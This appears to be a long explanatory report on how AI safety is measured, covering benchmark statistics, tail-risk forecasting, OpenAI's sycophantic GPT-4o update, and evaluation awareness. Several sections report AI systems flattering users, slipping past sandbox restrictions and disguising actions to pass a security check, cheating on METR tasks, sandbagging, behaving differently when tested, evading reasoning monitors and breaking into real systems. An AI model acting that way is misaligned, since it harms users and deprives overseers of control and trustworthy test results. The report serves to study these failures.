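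The audit covers the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates. Some of the suites do not test for harmful compliance. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are harmless requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

### When the assumptions fail

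All these figures assume that the prompts are independent trials. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar items and ρ is the correlation within a group. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones. That would still be enough to halve the odds at a rate of 1%, but no longer to cut them tenfold. The correction is approximate, but such correlation always makes a clean run more likely and therefore weaker evidence.

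Published results seldom contain enough detail to make the correction. In nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users experience.

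One safe answer to a prompt does not show that a language model will always answer it safely, because the model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request many times before it complies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers to each was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the best results, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

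Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A result with no failures on the original wording would have been correct, but of little use for predicting how the model would respond to users who phrased the question differently.

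Here the assumption that the prompts represent real use fails, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not fix it. A model could pass every test prompt and fail on almost everything else. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That isn't surprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for anything dangerous. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

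The calculations also assume accurate scoring. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and if that judge misses half of the harmful ones, the upper bound for AdvBench rises from 0.57% to about 1.15%. A judge that catches more, including borderline answers, makes the test more informative because it raises the measured harm rate, which can lift a category above the rate below which a result with no failures is useless.

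### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

A pass-or-fail count does not distinguish a model that nearly complied from one that was never close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from Anthropic, uses the near misses to estimate what will happen when a model handles many more queries than anyone tested.

For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

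ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line to the ten scores and extend it. The score that one query in n will exceed is then −(ln n + b)/a.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability p of two in a billion of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a p of 1 in 22,000, so −ln p falls from 20 to 10. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, to 5 and then 2.5. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have a 0.7% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have an 8% chance. The tester can therefore forecast a serious weakness without having seen any harmful answers.

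Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

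Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.17 on average, and three times out of four it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested whether some system prompt among tens of thousands would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 when no prompt in the test sample had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

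The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that attackers may change their approach as they learn about a model. They also checked their forecasts against simulated deployments of at most 500,000 queries. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has tested that.

Measuring p by ordinary sampling takes a great many samples when p is tiny. Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version of it, draw answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They then used such estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions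 were close. The test was fairly easy, since the split was random and most of the unseen requests were probably rewordings of requests they had already measured. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors rarely have.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues did much worse in a later study of real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 when compared with the result for 2,050 others.

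Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several sources. Chance variation among the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true tail is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If later queries include a rare kind that the test sample missed, the forecast will be too low, perhaps far too low. They built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, but a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Jones and colleagues had a single language model write the queries about each substance, so their samples probably missed fewer rare kinds than a sample of real messages would.

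If common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They fine-tuned it to make the forecast from a small sample match the results on a large one. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password example and about threefold on the toxic messages. The training needs safeguards because it can make a model more predictable by making it worse. Without them, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50% while the forecast improved. The largest model they used had eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this works on leading models.

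### Predicting success on a new task

Other researchers try to predict what a model can do. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each task on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and a written rubric defines the levels. The language model GPT-4o rated the tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The full set of tasks contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

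A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Questions in the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K typically demand levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model answered 90.5% of them correctly. On the hard part of OlymMATH, which demands levels of around 4 or 5, it answered 13.3% correctly. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but the model's average score on one would have been a poor guide to its score on the other.

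To make forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each one uses a question's ratings on the 18 scales, and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly. The table gives the AUC (the measure of ranking used for the sepsis alarm) from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, averaged across the language models with more weight on the stronger ones. It also includes two other methods that work from the text of the question.

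| Questions to predict | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The stated probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks. An assessor who knew only a model's average score could not rank the questions and would have an AUC of 0.5.

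On new benchmarks, the AUC for GPT-4o was still 0.83, but for o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because the 63 tasks do not cover every combination of demands and include too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If so, predictions will be worst for the newest models unless someone keeps adding harder questions. The later set described in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) is also short of hard questions, with none at level 5 on any scale and few at level 4.

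Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure looks like a misdescribed AUC, which measures how well predictions rank successes above failures, not the share of predictions that are right. The preprint reports AUCs for these two models of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would already have been 71% accurate for that model.

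ADeLe needs a record of the same model's successes and failures on tasks with similar demands, just as the forecasts of rare answers need test queries that resemble later ones. It also assumes that the rubrics capture what makes a task hard, which may be less true for agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts whether coding agents will complete particular tasks, notes that the problem statement often conveys the full difficulty of a question-and-answer task but not of an agent's task. The study also found that an agent's ability is roughly the sum of one part due to the language model and another due to the software around it. If this holds more widely, assessors could use results on the model and the software to estimate how an untested combination of them will perform, which would help with the many systems that nobody has time to test.

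Other evidence suggests caution in generalizing even between similar tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well models estimate probabilities for individual cases without training examples. Performance varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, and success at predicting some fields often did not carry over to another. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also unreliable. The study recommends validating a model on each prediction task separately, which is much more work than rating the task's demands.

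To assess safety, an assessor must also know what a model tends to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) discusses how to measure these propensities. ADeLe's scales may indicate whether a model can write a convincing phishing email, but estimating how often it will write one when asked still requires tests like AdvBench.

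## Two OpenAI models whose faults appeared in use

A model can pass AdvBench and every similar test suite and still have a fault that none of them measures. OpenAI has published accounts of two such models. One flattered its users, and the other worked around restrictions its developers expected it to respect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic. It praised users without good reason and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

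OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. To update a model, the company has it answer many prompts and scores the answers using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The fault in the Waymo cars that drove past school buses also came from a combination.

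The table lists the main checks before release. Some of the results come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
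| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | The feel of the model in long hands-on sessions | Some said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, the company had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' impressions. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

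Users noticed the flattery at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to an earlier version that took about 24 hours.

The restored version dated from late March and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that the problem went back more than one update. If the company had restored an even older version, it would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

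### Good scores on other properties

OpenAI's release decision relied on inferring from other properties that the model would not flatter users too much. The scores for coding and for refusing malicious requests may all have been accurate, but none of them measured flattery.

The A/B test was misleading because the fault raised the score. People tend to like flattery, so a larger trial would only have shown that preference more clearly. OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, so the update had been trained in part to do well on the test that led to its release.

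OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. But OpenAI's release process did not include such a test. A developer can find gaps like this by checking which of its own rules have no test.

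OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. So the offline test predicted the change in real use fairly well. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, and the agreement means less if the same grader produced all these figures.

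### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring. The company's existing evaluations had not revealed any of the behaviour that followed. Earlier models' behaviour had also provided little indication of it, because they usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs.

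The new model often kept trying when restrictions blocked it. During an evaluation of its ability, not its safety, it was told to report results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. After about an hour, the model found a way past the restrictions on outside access and published its result. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing to get through. It stated this purpose openly in its reasoning and to the user.

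OpenAI's controls had mostly approved or blocked one action at a time. But a model that takes hundreds of steps can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable, and it can use each refusal to learn what the controls miss.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's work and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

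### Replaying the incidents

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity.

A replay like this is a good way to test whether new safeguards would have caught known failures. The old and new safeguards face roughly the same situations, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain an improvement. But as OpenAI points out, the model does not always behave the same way twice, and the reconstruction is imperfect. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguards may have had nothing to catch. The useful figure is the share of attempts they caught, but OpenAI published neither the number of attempts nor the number caught.

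If there were 30 serious attempts and the monitor caught them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 9.5%. Even that would be optimistic for new incidents, because the engineers designed the safeguards with these ones in mind. The replay also can't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose situations in which something had gone wrong.

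The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. An assessor who graded actions by their likely effect might not rate that as low severity.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Over the next several weeks, it observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. However, nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of sessions, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

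### Replaying ordinary conversations

A replay can estimate ordinary failure rates if the developer samples situations at random. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI now uses before some releases. The researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the new model write another. A grading model then counts known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

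OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

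The method did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of fault, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, the simulation was closer for eight, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

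Some evidence suggests that the audit can find unexpected faults. The researchers applied it in retrospect to GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. This is only one example, though, and the fault was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The flattery of April 2025 was visible in single answers, so a simulation could have produced it, but someone would still have had to count it as a fault. Each simulation also ends after one answer, so it cannot show how months of flattery affect a person.

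### Who bears the risk of a limited release

OpenAI argues that test conditions never fully match real use, so developers should first release a model to a few people, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. Both cases support the premise. But the GPT-4o update did have a limited release, the A/B test, and the results wrongly favoured the update. OpenAI counted clicks and return visits, and learned of the fault only when users could complain in their own words. The limited release of the long-horizon model worked because staff could read a record of its actions and recognise them as wrong, and were not just checking whether users liked it.

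For ChatGPT, the size of a trial matters less than what OpenAI measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite the company's later estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including no such users. A trial would need roughly 27,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at 95% confidence, that an update had doubled the rate. OpenAI could easily supply that many. But in early 2025 it was not searching conversations for signs of distress, so it would have missed the change in a trial of any size. For much rarer harms, a small first stage reveals as little as it does with driverless cars.

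The objection to learning about a model's faults from its use is that other people bear the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days and cannot account for most of these cases, but they show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot validates whatever users tell it. Users had not agreed to take part in a test, and OpenAI had told them little about the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

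Employees who try an experimental model are better informed, but an internal release can affect outsiders too. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result the long-horizon model had published, yet six later record entries on the same benchmark cited it. Those citations did no obvious harm, but a leaked secret would have been just as hard to take back. A day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed a separate and more serious incident in which a model under evaluation had broken into another company's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

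The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objects to what it did next. He argues that learning from deployment works if developers use each incident to find and fix the underlying problem. If they only patch the incident, he expects that the model will still be disposed to get past its restrictions, and that a more capable successor will find ways that the monitor misses. The replay partly supports him, since the model still attempted misaligned actions and the reported improvement was in catching them.

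Limited release therefore seems defensible as a last test for faults that simulation and targeted evaluations cannot reveal. It is most defensible when participants have agreed to it, someone reviews what the model does, and the developer can undo the likely damage. The A/B test met few of these conditions. The internal release met more, but the model could escape its sandbox, which left everyone else poorly protected.

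### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes to run an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added a test set for emotional reliance. But the commercial pressure remained, and that same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

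The changes of 2026 extend to models that only staff can use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. Monitors cover all of the model's tool use, both inside the company and among customers, and inside the company they can alert someone who can stop the work.

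Some evidence suggests that Astra's tendencies changed as well as the monitoring, which partly answers Mowshowitz. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training ended, the model tried to get around a restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, so OpenAI also simulated 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misalignment, and Sol's drew 73.

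Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, Astra's rate of such actions is below about one in 18,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. OpenAI warns that the simulation is weaker evidence about use by customers, whose work differs from that of its staff. Six days after the release, it added a note to the system card saying that finding no failures in its restriction tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

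## Models that recognise a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were correct, but they only showed how the cars behaved in laboratories. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

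Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025, in which researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All the models tended to answer "test" too often.

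In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct comparison that showed worse behaviour in tests than in use. The natural worry is that a model will do the opposite and behave better in a test, as the cars did.

### Worse in the test than in use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six models responded correctly to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. According to the news site Infobae, the test was called "respecting warnings" and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models made the right decision less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

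The models also often stated in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. They did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But recognising the test does not seem to have caused the gap on its own, because telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance.

The models' success depended on the purpose they attributed to the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads). The overall success rate was 46.1%.

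A hypothetical case shows how a wrong guess could have this effect. An agent clearing disk space finds a note in a folder telling it not to delete the contents. If it takes the note for a warning, it leaves the folder alone. If it takes the note for a planted instruction, it may ignore the note and delete the files, which the test records as a failure. In real work the agent has less reason to suspect a trick.

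The attempts with correct guesses may have been easier in other ways, so those percentages do not establish cause and effect. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they told the models either the test's right objective or a wrong one. Stating the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it substantially. The gap between test and use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

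However, the experiment took place inside the test, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. The researchers acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and some of the gap may exist because the test cases were harder. They also studied only six models and could count recognition only where a model wrote it down.

The gap varied so much between models that an assessor cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. Suppose model A succeeds in 50% of test cases and model B in 60%. If the gap is 35 points for A and 12 for B, then A is the better model in real use, at 85% against 72%. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), fixed tests are still useful for comparing models and catching regressions. Such comparisons are safest when the difference between two models' scores is larger than the likely difference between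 their gaps.

### When awareness makes a model look safer

Other experiments have found that a model can behave better when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less when they detected an emissions test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, its covert harmful behaviour increased, and when they added awareness, the behaviour decreased. A test that such a model recognises will therefore understate the risk.

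Scores on tests of dangerous abilities can be too low for a different reason. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a risk report in which Anthropic warns that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve their chances of release or to reduce monitoring. People could also instruct a model to sandbag.

Training may determine whether a model that recognises a test appears safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model refused an ordinary request for help with a terrorist plot, as the normal version did. But researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded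 and making the grader visible. For this model, a safety test that looked like a graded exercise would have overstated the risk in ordinary conversation. An assessor therefore cannot tell whether a model's score is too high or too low just from knowing that it recognised the test.

### Metagaming

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the origin of such reasoning. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In the study, it means that a model reasons about how its work is graded or monitored when nothing in the scenario brings this up.

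Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. An agent that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested. The reasoning can also be mistaken. A model may correctly conclude that someone is testing its alignment but misjudge which answer the grader wants, as many of Hsu and Arnesen's models seem to have done.

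Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined OpenAI's o3 at successive points during training that rewarded it for solving difficult problems, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment. Metagaming of all kinds also increased on tests of ability. It increased even where the model's reasoning had not become longer, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the rise. The researchers suspect that thinking about the grader helps a model score well on many kinds of task. If so, this kind of training will tend to reinforce it.

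Later training had mixed effects on o3. In one test, the model learns that scoring well on a set of questions will block its release. Metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% of responses at the end of the problem-solving phase to 54.5% in the released version, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log of readings that break a limit, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

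The second result may be a success, or the model may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader while still acting on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened. If it was the latter, the good behaviour might not carry over to places where the model thinks nobody is watching. They give the example of a customer with strict rules on data storage, where a model might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged.

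In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations by its staff and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are hundreds of times lower than Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real use, but the two studies counted different things. OpenAI's earlier study sampled ordinary traffic, most of which gives a model no reason to think about oversight, while Hsu and Arnesen looked at moments that resembled a safety test.

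### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

A model that reasons about how a task is graded may also find a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026 this spoiled a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests leading models and reviews AI companies' risk reports. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and its measured time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

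| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

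METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. OpenAI supplied the scores, and the trend would be a poor guide if this model departed from it.

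METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in its internal use, which suggested that the company would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thought a conventional test before release could not settle the question, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

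Newer models appear to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. But OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The lower cheating rate may be a real improvement, since developers had strong reasons to work on the problem after the summer of 2026, but the benchmark score cannot rule out the explanation that worried METR.

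### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the test environment during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but this was false because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

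Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide this behaviour. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and a model that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, objects that the companies whose systems were entered had never agreed to take part in the tests.

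What such a test measures is unclear. A tester tells the model that the target is simulated so that it will attempt an attack that would be wrong against a real target. A model that believes the tester and attacks has done as it was asked, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the target was real. Anthropic's judgement depends on which clues the models ignored and how clear those clues were.

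Habitually ignoring such clues would be dangerous outside a laboratory too. In up to 23.5% of the real-use cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models stated that they were being evaluated when they were working on somebody's actual files. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic already tells Claude in its published principles to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. The four incidents suggest that the models had not fully learned to do this.

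Isolation of the test environment is one of the conditions for a valid result. Assessors can check it before the test begins, without relying on the model to detect a mistake they missed.

### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better-designed tests would not be enough to verify claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing produces the same record of behaviour as a model that never had one, so assessors who see only that record cannot tell the two apart.

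In the terms of Kaur's likelihood ratio, clean results then leave the odds where they were, however many there are.

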